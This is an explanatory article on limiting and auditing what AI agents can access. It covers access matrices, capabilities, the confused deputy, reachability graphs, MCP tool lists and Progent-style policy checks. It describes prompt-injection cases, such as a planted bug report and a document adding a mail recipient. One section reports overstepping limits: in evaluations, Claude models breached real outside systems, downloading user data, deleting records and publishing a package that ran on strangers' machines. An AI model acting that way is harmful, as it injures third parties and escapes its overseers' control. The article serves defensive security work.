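# Listing, Limiting and Revoking What an AI Agent Can Access

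## Permissions, capabilities and an agent's reach

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs can use which files, machines and services, and for what purposes. Its basic ideas date from the 1960s and 1970s, when many users began to share one computer and designers had to keep one user's mistakes or malice from harming the rest. Access control now also has to cover AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it reads a task, chooses an operation, reads the result and chooses again. It can edit code or send mail only because somebody has given it access to the necessary accounts and programs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes the central requirement as giving an agent enough access for its task without exceeding what the user delegated.

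### From text to action

A language model outputs text, which changes nothing until an ordinary program acts on it. The model proposes a call by writing the name of a tool ("read file", "send message") and its arguments (a path, a recipient). The harness, the program around the model, parses the proposal and executes the call. A service then does the work, such as a file system returning a file or a mail server delivering a message. The harness adds the result to the model's input, and the model proposes its next call.

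Some tools are part of the harness and others run on separate servers, for which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard. An MCP server publishes a list of its tools with a description of each, and any harness that supports the protocol can discover and call them. The protocol also has an authorization specification, based on the web standard OAuth 2.1, but Zhou and Zhang group it with standards that cover the identity of the two ends of a connection and only coarse limits on access. A tool's presence on the list means that the model can call it, but something else has to check whether a particular use is allowed.

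That check can happen at any point after the model has written its proposal. A program in the harness can compare the call and its arguments with a set of rules before executing anything, which is how Progent, one of the systems in the survey, works. Software below the harness can intercept what the tool does once it runs. For example, ceLLMate examines the web requests a browser sends, and AgentBound confines MCP server processes. The service that receives a request can also refuse it based on its own records.

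Where a check runs matters because different information is available in each place. A rule in the harness can use the command "run the test script" but not the list of files the script will open. The operating system has that list, but usually has no information about the task the files are for. A remote service may have only a valid request from a known account. A line in the prompt such as "do not touch production" may change which calls the model proposes, but it is not a check because it cannot block a call.

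### The release agent and its access matrix

A coding agent, here called the release agent, prepares software releases. Its owner has declared four resources for it: a code repository, where it can change working branches and read the main branch, from which releases ship; a command line on a test machine (the test shell); a chat channel it shares with the developers; and a helper agent to which it can hand parts of the job. The declaration omits two facts. The test machine also holds a deployment token, a small file whose contents give access to the company's production storage. The chat channel also has a bot that merges code into the main branch when it receives a command in a message.

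The usual way of writing down such an arrangement comes from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*. He drew a table, the access matrix, with a row for each domain and a column for each object. A domain is a context that gives the programs running in it certain powers. A user's login is one example. Objects are the things that need protecting, such as files, terminals and processes, and domains count as objects too, since one domain may call or control another. Each cell holds a set of attributes such as "read" or "write". For the release agent and its surroundings the matrix could look like this:

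| | Working branches | Main branch | Test shell | Chat channel | Helper agent | Token file | Production storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release agent** | read, write | read | run | read, post | call | – | – |
| **Helper agent** | read | read | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Test-shell account** | read | read | – | – | – | read | – |
| **Merge bot** | read | read, merge | – | read | – | – | – |
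| **Deployment account** | – | – | – | – | – | – | read, write |

Commands on the test machine run under the test-shell account. Production storage identifies anyone who presents the token as the deployment account.

In a real system nearly all the cells are empty, so Lampson thought it impractical to store the table as it stands. One alternative is to cut it into columns and attach each column to its object. The result is an access-control list. The list for the main branch has four entries, and a program guarding the branch looks up whoever is asking. The other alternative is to cut the table into rows and attach each row to its domain. Each entry in a row, an object together with what the domain can do to it, is then a capability, and the row is a capability list or C-list. (In writing about AI, "capability" more often means something a model is good at. That sense has nothing to do with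 this one.)

It is easy to look up who can write to the main branch when permissions are stored by column, and what the release agent can use when they are stored by row. Many systems combine the two. When a program opens a file, for example, the operating system typically checks the file's access list once and gives the program a capability for all later reads and writes.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access-control lists and capabilities differ in more than notation, and calls the opposite view the Equivalence Myth. Its argument starts with the direction of the references. An access-control list is kept with the resource and points to users, so a program that wants the resource needs a separate way to name it, such as a file path, which anyone can write down. A capability is kept with the program and points to the resource, so one unforgeable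 reference can both name the resource and carry the right to use it.

Miller and colleagues also found a difference in how finely the two kinds of system can tell programs apart. Somebody has to maintain the names on an access-control list, so in practice the lists name user accounts, which change slowly, rather than running programs, which start and stop by the second. They knew of no list-based system that treated individual processes as separate subjects. This is awkward for agents, because if a developer starts an agent under her own login, an access list that names her account gives the agent the same access she has.

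The table can also mislead because it shows permissions at only one moment. Lampson's paper included rules for changing the cells. A domain with "owner" access to an object can add attributes for that object to any row, and a domain can copy an attribute to another domain only if the attribute carries a "copy flag". He wanted the flag because without it an undebugged subordinate program could give access away freely, and the same concern applies to a helper agent. According to Miller and colleagues, people kept teaching the table but forgot the rules, and the difference between list systems and capability systems lies in those rules.

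### Permission and authority

The matrix lists no permissions for the release agent on production storage and only "read" on the main branch. These entries are accurate, but the agent can still change both indirectly. It can run a command in the test shell, whose account can read the token file, and anyone who presents the token can write to production. It can also post a message in the chat channel, which causes the bot to merge code into main.

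A permission is an operation on a resource that a rule directly allows. Authority is every effect that the agent can cause, including effects that run through other programs, people and agents. Karp (2026) gave an example in a mailing-list discussion about capabilities. Suppose a rule lets you call a service that changes a database whenever you call it. Your permission covers only the call, but your authority includes the change to the database, even if no rule mentions you and the database together.

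Researchers do not use these words consistently. Zhou and Zhang define authority by what a principal *may* access and produce, which is closer to a statement of policy. Miller and colleagues (2003) used it for any ability to access a resource. In *Permission and Authority Revisited*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) trace the informal definitions to Miller's thesis and propose formal ones in a small model programming language. They also distinguish current authority from eventual authority, which is useful because an agent that lacks access now may be able to acquire it later.

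Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described this last difficulty in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, asking whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could access file X. Answering this means checking whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, whether he can change that list, whether he can change who is able to change it, and so on.

The same paper gives the standard statement of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The principle limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of programs that need examining afterward. Applied to permissions alone, it can fail to limit what an agent can do. The release agent's row already appears to grant little, and trimming it further, for example by removing "read" on the main branch, would not reduce the agent's authority over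 production. Moving the token to another machine or adding a rule to the bot about whose messages it obeys would do more, though neither would change the agent's own row for production or main.

### The confused deputy

The test shell runs under an account that can read the token file, so a command only has to name the file's path. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning access that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a building with no keys, where each door opens by itself for the people allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program requests a file by name without presenting a credential, and the operating system grants or refuses the request.

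*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of what can go wrong. It describes events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls his version "nearly true".

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. A customer who ran it could supply the name of a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff then altered the compiler to collect statistics about how people used the programming language, and to write them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To make this possible they gave the compiler a licence to write files in its home directory.
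3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. A customer learned that name and supplied it as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had its licence, and opened it. Debugging output overwrote the billing records, which were lost.

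Hardy explains the problems with the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject names in SYSX, but that directory didn't exist when the code was written, and some customers might have legitimate access to files there. It could reject BILL, but that was not the only sensitive file. The code for writing debugging output had been correct until the staff granted the licence, which made it wrong even though the code itself hadn't changed.

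Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having access from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between the two. Soon some applications needed more than two sources of access, and some of the access had nothing to do with files. By Hardy's last count, the rule for when a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

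With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to STAT and use it for statistics, and the customer would pass the compiler a reference to the output file instead of its name. A customer with no capability for BILL could not pass one to the compiler. Hardy reports that capability systems were usually smaller than their list-based equivalents, but he gives no figures, and he was senior architect at the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities.

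An agent that reads untrusted text while it holds its user's access is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose the release agent runs under a developer's login, and a stranger files a bug report that names a private file and asks for its contents in the reply. If the model proposes reading the file, the file system checks only the developer's account and allows the read, even though the request came from the stranger. The agent is arguably in a worse position than the compiler, because the compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could in principle have specified whose authority each should use. The agent receives the stranger's words and the developer's in the same stream of text, and a model has to interpret them.

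Capabilities would stop this particular request, since the stranger has none for the private file to send along, but they would not stop every request like it. Miller and colleagues note that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write deputies that cannot be confused, but doesn't guarantee it. A program that tries every capability it holds until one works is as confused as before. The program has to keep track of what each capability is for. In an ordinary program, the programmer writes that connection into the code. In an agent, the model may pick the wrong capability because of something it has read, so the harness has to maintain the connection or else withhold the capability from the model until the task calls for it.

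### What has to work for a limit to hold

All of this assumes that requests are checked. Under the principle Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, a system must check the requester's rights on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It must also reliably identify where each request came from. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as happens with an open file, because any change in access must then be applied to every remembered result.

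The component that checks access is called a reference monitor. The term dates from work for the US Air Force's Electronic Systems Division in the early 1970s, a programme that also produced Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. A reference monitor must check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to inspect it and judge whether it works.

The release agent's harness can meet the first of these conditions for tool calls, since no tool runs without it. It cannot do so for files on the test machine, because a shell command, once started, can open the token file without going through the harness again. Complete mediation requires a check in the operating system for those files and a check at the storage service for production storage.

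The trusted computing base of a limit is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the limit to hold. In a simple example from Saltzer and Schroeder, a hardware register confines each program to its own part of memory, and a supervisor program loads the register. If the supervisor loads the wrong values, the confinement fails even though the hardware works correctly. When the harness enforces a rule, the trusted computing base includes the harness, the operating system and the machine they run on. It doesn't have to include the model, as long as the harness refuses forbidden calls no matter what the model writes. If the only limit is an instruction in the prompt, the model is part of the trusted computing base, and no one can inspect a language model the way the early designers meant to inspect a reference monitor.

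### How agents differ from ordinary programs

In conventional distributed software, programmers fix the possible sequences of calls in the code and keep that code separate from untrusted data. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent assembles its sequence of calls at runtime, from text that mixes instructions with outside material. They identify three difficulties that result.

People grant an agent access before its plan is complete. For example, the release agent must read the log of a failed test before it or its owner can identify the files the repair will involve. A grant (a recorded decision that gives an agent stated access on stated conditions) therefore has to let the agent investigate without giving it access to everything it might turn out to need. Different plans for the same task also need different access. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that processes approved records locally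 with one that fetches a broader set and sends it to a hosted analysis service. The second agent's plan may require every permission it has, even though the task could be done with less access. So "the smallest set of privileges that the job requires" is undefined until someone has chosen a plan.

Text can influence what an agent does without carrying any right, and an agent needs some of this influence to do its job. In another of their examples, a user has allowed an agent to send a report to a partner's contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as that contact, and a document the agent retrieves contains a request to copy in Bob as well. The directory supplies evidence for a choice the user has already permitted, while the request would add a new recipient, but the form of the two texts doesn't show this difference. Restricting the form of a source's answers doesn't help much. If a workflow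 lets a source answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a draft can leave the company, that one word still decides whether confidential data gets out. The test is whether anyone gave that source the right to decide.

An agent's actions can continue to have effects after the approval for them has ended. A helper agent may carry on after the agent that started it has changed its plan, and a copy of some data may remain after access to the original is lost. This problem is only partly new. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed what happens when an owner withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it, and engineers of distributed systems have long attached an identifier to each request so that a service can recognise a repeat. Zhou and Zhang argue that this identifier can be lost when an agent responds to a timeout by planning afresh. The agent may change the arguments, split the request in two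 or switch to another tool, so the second attempt no longer carries the first one's identifier. They base this on how agents work and leave open how often it happens in practice.

Even in the simple case, revoking the release agent's access can come too late. A developer approves a merge, the agent posts its message to the bot, and a minute later the developer changes their mind. Cancelling the agent's access to the channel prevents further messages, but the bot can still act on the first one if it hasn't already.

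## Listing everything an agent can reach

An owner can narrow or withdraw only the access they know about. The release agent can reach the token file and the merge bot, but its declaration lists neither. An inventory is a list of everything an agent can reach and the route to each item. No single program has all of this information. The harness has the tools, the operating system has the accounts and the firewall has the network rules, so somebody has to combine them.

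### The layers of an inventory

The easiest list to get is the one the harness sends to the model, which gives each tool's name, description and argument schema. It accurately shows which calls the model can propose, but not the range of values each argument can take. A tool called "read file" takes a path, and the path can name any file that the tool's account can open, which could be a few files or millions. Working out which resources a tool can reach requires a model of the application behind it. AC4A, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, uses such a model to map an application's operations to the permissions they require.

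A list of an agent's tools is nearly uninformative if one of them is a general shell. The shell can run any program its account is allowed to run, including one the agent has just written. An agent whose only tool is "run command" can therefore read files, call web services and do most of what forty separate tools would allow. Two agents with only this tool have very different access if one runs on an empty test machine and the other on a laptop with its owner's mail open. Removing a "read file" tool from an agent that keeps its shell usually leaves it able to read the same files. The inventory for an agent with a shell has to describe the account the shell runs under and the machine it runs on.

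That machine may hold credentials in configuration files, browser profiles and environment variables (named values that a program normally passes to every program it starts). Scanners can search for strings that look like known kinds of key, and a password vault records what it issued. Both can miss credentials that don't exist until a program asks for them. On many cloud machines, for example, any program can send a request to a local address and get a short-lived key to the machine's own cloud account. A key's text also rarely shows what the key gives access to, and only the service that accepts it has that information.

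An agent started under a developer's login also has her group memberships, her shared drives and any websites where her browser is still logged in. The company directory can list the account's groups, but groups can contain other groups, and each application keeps its own record of what a group may do. Tool servers add more accounts, because each server runs under one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites work by Bühler and colleagues showing that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to their host machine. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes three scenarios in which the execution environment gave the agent more authority than its intended use required, and ambient authority spread through its tool calls.

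Firewall rules, routing tables and proxy settings list the network routes an agent can use. They describe the traffic that somebody intended to allow, but not what happens beyond a permitted destination. For example, a rule that allows connections to a package registry, a public store of software that other machines download and run, may let the agent publish software there as well as download it. Even a read-only tool can send information out, because fetching a web page sends the server an address that the model wrote. Running a program that attempts forbidden connections from the agent's environment helps, but it tests only the destinations somebody thought to try.

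Other agents appear in the harness's configuration or in a company register, usually as a name and a description. An entry may leave out the agent's tools, its credentials and the further agents it can call, though another agent may be able to reach all of these indirectly if this one acts on its requests. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats this as a problem to solve before any agent runs. It examines how the permissions of several agents in a company may combine across departments and security domains, and uses the result to identify configurations that need an approval step or a redesign.

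People and bots that act on the agent's messages are the hardest to list. A chat system can list a channel's members and installed bots, and a bot's settings show which messages trigger it, but no configuration file records that one engineer approves whatever the agent recommends. An inventory can still include people, but it should mark access through them as needing their consent, because a person, unlike a bot following its rule, can refuse.

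### How MCP tool lists change

With MCP, the harness fetches the tool list from each server with a `tools/list` request, so the list can change after a developer installs the agent. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

Until July 2026, a Model Context Protocol connection began with a handshake, and a server could return different tools on different connections. The protocol's 28 July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) ended both. This should help auditors, because their copy of the tool list no longer depends on which connection fetched it. A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the client an explicit identifier, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument in a later call. Some of an agent's access may therefore depend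 on these arguments. An identifier could refer to an open browser or a half-finished order, and the tool's name wouldn't show which.

The revision also added a `server/discover` request, which a harness can use to learn what a server supports before using that server. The request is optional (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a log of discovery requests is not a full record of which agents use a server.

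Lists can still change. Under the earlier revisions, a server could notify its clients (the parts of the harness that connect to servers) that its tools had changed, and each client was supposed to fetch the list again. In a forum post headed *MCP*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes a command-line client that ignored the notification, so new tools stayed unavailable until the session restarted. It is more dangerous for an auditor to rely on last month's copy of a list, because the agent may have tools that the auditor has never seen.

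The descriptions can also change, which matters because the model reads them and may act on them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares following outside instructions, including MCP descriptions, to loading new code into a running program. Browsers have had to solve that problem for scripts, but they can identify the site a script came from. The source of an instruction in an agent's input is much harder to establish. ETDI, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, has providers sign each tool definition, number its versions and declare the permissions the tool needs, so an inventory can record which version somebody reviewed. The signature identifies the provider, but it can't show that the tool does only what its definition describes.

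### Following one resource to the next

A single graph can combine the layers, with a node for each resource and an arrow from A to B wherever access to A gives access to B. The following procedure then computes the list.

1. Write down the declared resources.
2. Follow the arrows from every resource on the list and add any resource that isn't there yet.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds nothing.

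In symbols, if $D$ is the set of declared resources, then $R_0 = D$ and $R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \{b : a \to b \text{ for some } a \in R_k\}$. The inventory is the first $R_k$ that equals $R_{k+1}$. There must be one, because the graph is finite and the list never shrinks. For the release agent it takes three passes:

| Pass | Arrows followed | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Repository, test shell, chat channel, helper agent |
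| 1 | The test-shell account can read the token file; a message in the channel makes the bot merge code | Deployment token, main branch |
| 2 | Production storage accepts the token as proof of the deployment account | Production storage |
| 3 | None leads anywhere new | Nothing |

The list has grown from four declared resources to seven. The agent could already read the main branch as part of the repository, so the new entry means it can also change that branch. The helper agent adds nothing to the list because it can only read branches. A program can compute the full list by following each arrow once, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

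Some arrows depend on more than one condition. The token opens production storage only from a machine that can connect to the storage service, as the test machine can. Merging is useful to the agent only because the agent can also write to the branch that the bot merges. An accurate graph stores each of these as a rule, such as "token and network route give storage", and the procedure applies a rule once all its conditions are on the list. Recording every condition shows the owner more ways to remove access. For example, blocking connections from the test machine to the storage service would take storage off the list even with the token still in place, as long as no other machine within the agent's reach could connect.

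Surapani and colleagues separate a delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom, from an information graph, which records where content came from and where it can flow. The release agent's route to the main branch appears only in the information graph, because nobody delegated merging to it. An inventory based only on recorded permissions would therefore have six entries and omit the main branch.

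### When a complete list can be computed

The procedure above assumes that the arrows don't change. In practice, people and agents create files, start helpers and pass on access, so the graph grows while the agent works. Two results from the 1970s show how much the rules for changing access affect whether anyone can still compute the full list.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, took the access matrix and gave an exact form to the rules that change it. A system in their model has a fixed set of rights and a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if so, carries out a series of basic operations. There are six of these: enter a right in a cell, delete a right from a cell, create a subject, destroy a subject, create an object and destroy an object. A subject is an active party such as a user or a program,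 with its own row in the matrix. A command for sharing a file might look like this:

```
command share(owner, friend, file)
    if "own" is in cell (owner, file)
    then enter "read" into cell (friend, file)
```

They then asked whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can put a given right into a cell that did not already contain it, which they called a leak. They proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix.

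The proof simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, inside the matrix. A Turing machine moves along a tape and rewrites one symbol at a time. The proof represents each square of the tape as a subject, stores the square's symbol as a right the subject has over itself, and links neighbouring squares with another right. A further right marks the machine's position and current state. Each of the machine's instructions becomes a command, and creating a subject lengthens the tape. One last command enters the right in question when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict the leak could therefore predict whether any program will finish, which Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

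The theorem concerns all rule systems at once, but some particular ones are easy to analyse. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the question is decidable when every command contains just one basic operation. That restriction is severe, because even "create a file and make its creator the owner" needs two operations. The question is also decidable when commands cannot create anything, because the matrix then has a finite number of possible states, although there may be far too many to search in practice.

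Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security*, fixed the rules in advance and got a fast answer. Their take-grant model is a graph in which an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. In its usual form it has four rules:

- **Take:** if x has the right "take" over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- **Grant:** if x has the right "grant" over y, x can give y any right that x has.
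- **Create:** x can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights that it has over another node.

Suppose that every node is a subject and can use these rules. Then x can obtain a right over z exactly when some node already has that right and a chain of take and grant arrows connects x to that node. Surprisingly, the direction of the arrows in the chain doesn't matter. Say that a supervising agent S has "take" over a worker W, and that S can read a file that W cannot. W has no rights over S, but it can still end up with access to the file:

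1. W creates a new node N, with take and grant rights over it.
2. S takes the grant right over N from W.
3. S grants N its own right to read the file.
4. W takes that right from N.

These steps need S to cooperate, and the theorem assumes that everyone does. A positive answer means only that the transfer is possible if the parties cooperate. This assumption is sensible for agents, since a misleading document could be enough to get S to help. A program can look for a connecting chain in one pass over the graph, so the time grows linearly with the graph's size. If some nodes are passive, such as files, direction does matter in places and the test is more complicated, but it still takes linear time.

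The contrast is a reason to prefer a few fixed rules to an expressive policy language. If access spreads only by taking and granting, a program can recompute an agent's reach after every change. If teams can instead write rules such as "if the ticket has this label and the build has passed, create an account and let it deploy", the system moves toward the general model, for which no checking program can always give the right answer.

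A company that needs such rules can still compute an overestimate of what an agent can reach. It can treat the outside conditions in every rule as met, ignore deletions, and use one node to represent all future objects of the same type. The number of nodes and rights is then finite, so the computation ends, and anything missing from the result is out of reach under those rules. The result might also include false alarms, such as production storage that the agent could reach only with an approval nobody intends to give.

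### Recovering the list from code, logs and registers

Both theorems take the starting access as given. For agents, the record of that access is often wrong because tools change and documentation falls behind. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the tool list in three stages. First, a program reads the agent's source code, follows its imports and configuration files, and collects everything that looks like a tool. A language model then writes a request designed to trigger each candidate. The system runs the agent on that request in a controlled environment and checks its execution trace, a record of the calls it made, to see whether the tool exists. Finally, a language model suggests tools that the code search may have missed, and the system checks them the same way.

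To test this, they made a pool of 20 tools, including web search, database access, Gmail operations and tools on MCP servers, and assembled 500 agents with random selections from it. The method found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that did not exist. It also found every tool in six agent set-ups that other developers had built. Removing parts of the method showed what each contributed:

| Source of the starting list | How candidates were checked | Real tools found | Invented tools per real tool |
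|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Execution trace | 99.7% | 0 |
| Source code | Language model's judgement | 81.6% | 0.52 |
| Source code | No check | 89.5% | 3.46 |
| The agent's own answer | Execution trace | 93.8% | 0.01 |
| None | Execution trace | 15.2% | 0 |

Asking an agent what tools it has works fairly well, though it missed about one tool in sixteen. The method does much worse when the code is incomplete, which is when a company most needs it. Betser and colleagues simulated incomplete code by deleting tools from the extracted list. With 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 tools missing, the suggestion stage recovered about a fifth of the missing ones, and with 15 missing it recovered 14%. Coverage rose to between 94% and 98% when they supplied a checklist, but the checklist contained all 20 tools. That result shows that the method can confirm suspected tools, but it is little evidence that the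 method can find tools nobody suspects.

AgenTRIM also lists tools without the resources they reach. A tool that reads and writes a database gets one entry, whichever database it opens. The rewritten descriptions can miss access too, because they are based on the inputs and outputs in the trace. For another experiment, Betser and colleagues made a weather tool whose code also copied a protected system file. The new description they print covers retrieving weather information for a location and doesn't mention the file. It removed the advertising that had drawn agents to the tool, but an inventory built from it would omit the tool's most important access.

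By contrast, any resource that appears in a log of past activity was within reach at the time, so if it isn't in the inventory, the inventory is incomplete. A resource's absence from the log is only weak evidence that the agent can't reach it, because the agent may have had no reason to use it. In AgenTRIM's runs on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, agents used only about a quarter of the tools available. The release agent could work for a year without opening the token file, and if a script did open it, the harness log might not show that. Observed use is therefore a lower bound on what the agent can reach, and a longer log improves the bound only if the agent's tasks and circumstances vary.

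A company can't determine how many agents it has from code or logs, so some companies keep registers. In May 2025, Microsoft announced agent identities for Entra, its directory of staff and application accounts. An agent built in Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry, two Microsoft development tools, gets its own directory entry, so administrators can find it and manage its access separately from its developer's. Services that accept this identity can also log the agent's name instead of the developer's, which makes observed use easier to collect. The register is much less useful for finding access that doesn't pass through the directory. It could list the release agent and its helper but omit the token file and the fact that the bot obeys chat messages. An agent that a developer starts on a laptop under her own login may not be listed at all.

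### Anthropic's evaluations with an open internet connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when the assumed list of what a model could reach left out one network route. Anthropic was testing its Claude models on exercises that required retrieving a hidden piece of information from another machine. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environment. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

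On 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had left a test environment, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching its records. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. The first search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of a connection, and found nothing else as serious.

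The table combines Anthropic's accounts with SC Media's report on the fourth incident, *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

| Model | What it reached |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's application and infrastructure credentials and a production database; it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The public registry of Python software; 15 systems that ran a package it published there; a security company's credentials and database |
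| Internal research model | One company's internet-facing application and the cloud account behind it |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Administrator access to one outside machine, further credentials, and one person's personal information |

The Mythos 5 run shows how much can be missing from a list when one connection is left off. The open connection led to the registry, which led to machines that install software from it. One of those machines held stored credentials, and the credentials gave access to a database. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular could have listed those machines in advance, because strangers owned them. If an agent can reach the internet, its owner can't complete the list and has to control the route to the internet instead.

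The case also shows that a sample of logs can easily miss rare events. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before July the company generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after evaluations.

In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the false statement in the prompt, which led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was also biased toward believing that these systems were part of the exercise, despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

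Most of the changes that followed bring the list of what testers assume an agent can reach closer to what it can actually reach. Cyber evaluations now run without internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model's own API, and the keys for it stay outside the test environment. Someone must verify this configuration before every evaluation. Before a series of runs, testers should also have the model probe the environment under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same practices. It also moved its high-risk internal cyber evaluations to stronger isolation and added a monitor that can block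 a call before it runs.

While making these changes, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for the same kind of error. It found various misconfigured environments that models had made use of, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

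## Fitting permissions to a task and checking each call

The release agent's inventory has seven resources, but few of its jobs need all of them. Repairing a failing test requires a working branch, the test shell and a way to message the developers. Shipping a release also requires the merge bot. If the owner grants everything any job might need, the agent has all that access during every job. The alternative is to fit permissions to each task and check every call against them, but then somebody has to work out what each task needs.

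### Four ways to narrow access

An owner can limit which tools the model sees, which calls the harness accepts, which values each argument may take, and how much of the result comes back. The table shows how each limit applies to the release agent's chat tool.

| Limit | Example | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The harness leaves the chat tool off the list it sends to the model | Call the tool by name, unless something refuses the call |
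| Accepted calls | The harness refuses every call to the chat tool | Reach the chat service another way, such as through a shell with network access |
| Argument values | The harness accepts posts only to the developers' channel | Post any text there, including a merge command |
| Returned results | A search of the channel returns only today's messages | Use today's messages for any purpose |

Hiding a tool limits an agent only when the harness or the server also refuses calls to tools that aren't on the list. The harness hides a tool by leaving its description out of the model's input, but the model can still write the tool's name, which may appear earlier in the conversation or in a document. If the harness passes on every well-formed call, that call will run. Refusing calls at the server is stronger because it also covers other programs that connect there. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability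 Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, base a defence on hiding tools and explicitly assume that the software serving the model treats the visible tools as the only callable ones.

Limiting results protects data that a permitted call would otherwise return in full, but the agent may mistake a partial answer for a complete one. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) is a benchmark for agents authorized to see only part of the evidence.

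### One call through a policy check

Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, checks both the tool and its arguments. A policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, and it can include a fallback for calls it blocks. Suppose the owner asks the release agent to repair a failing date test and tell the developers when it passes. In simplified notation, the policy could be:

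```
allow   edit_file     when branch matches "^fix/"
allow   run_tests     when suite in ["dates", "unit"]
forbid  post_message  when text matches "^/merge"
        fallback: return "Merging is not part of this task."
allow   post_message  when channel == "release-dev"
```

The tests pass, and the model proposes posting "/merge fix/dates" to the "release-dev" channel.

1. Progent selects the two rules for `post_message` and puts the forbid rule first.
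2. It tests the call's arguments against that rule. The text begins with "/merge", so the rule applies.
3. It runs the fallback instead of the call. The chat service receives nothing, and the model gets the refusal message as the tool's result.
4. The model tries again with "The date tests now pass on fix/dates". The forbid rule no longer applies and the allow rule does, so the harness sends the message.

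Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A fallback can also stop the agent or ask the user what to do. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same decision.

How well a rule works depends on how well its writer knows the service behind the tool. For example, the forbid rule above fails if the bot also accepts merge requests in plain English. Allowing only a few fixed messages would be safer, but then the agent couldn't explain an unexpected problem.

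The check also covers only the call itself. Once a command starts on the test machine, the harness can't control which files it opens. That includes the "dates" suite, which the policy allows and the agent has just edited.

### Who writes the policy

A developer can write the rules by hand. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their tasks, adapted Progent with handwritten rules. For code generation, these rules let the agent modify only the target file. Such a rule is exact, but it fits one kind of job and would block a repair that spans two files.

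Administrators usually write rules that apply to every task. Progent lets an organisation, a developer and a user each add a fixed policy, in order of priority. A lower policy can't allow a call that a higher one forbids, or forbid a call that a higher one explicitly allows, because Progent passes down only the calls that the higher policy left undecided. If a company explicitly allows all file reads, a user's stricter rule has no effect.

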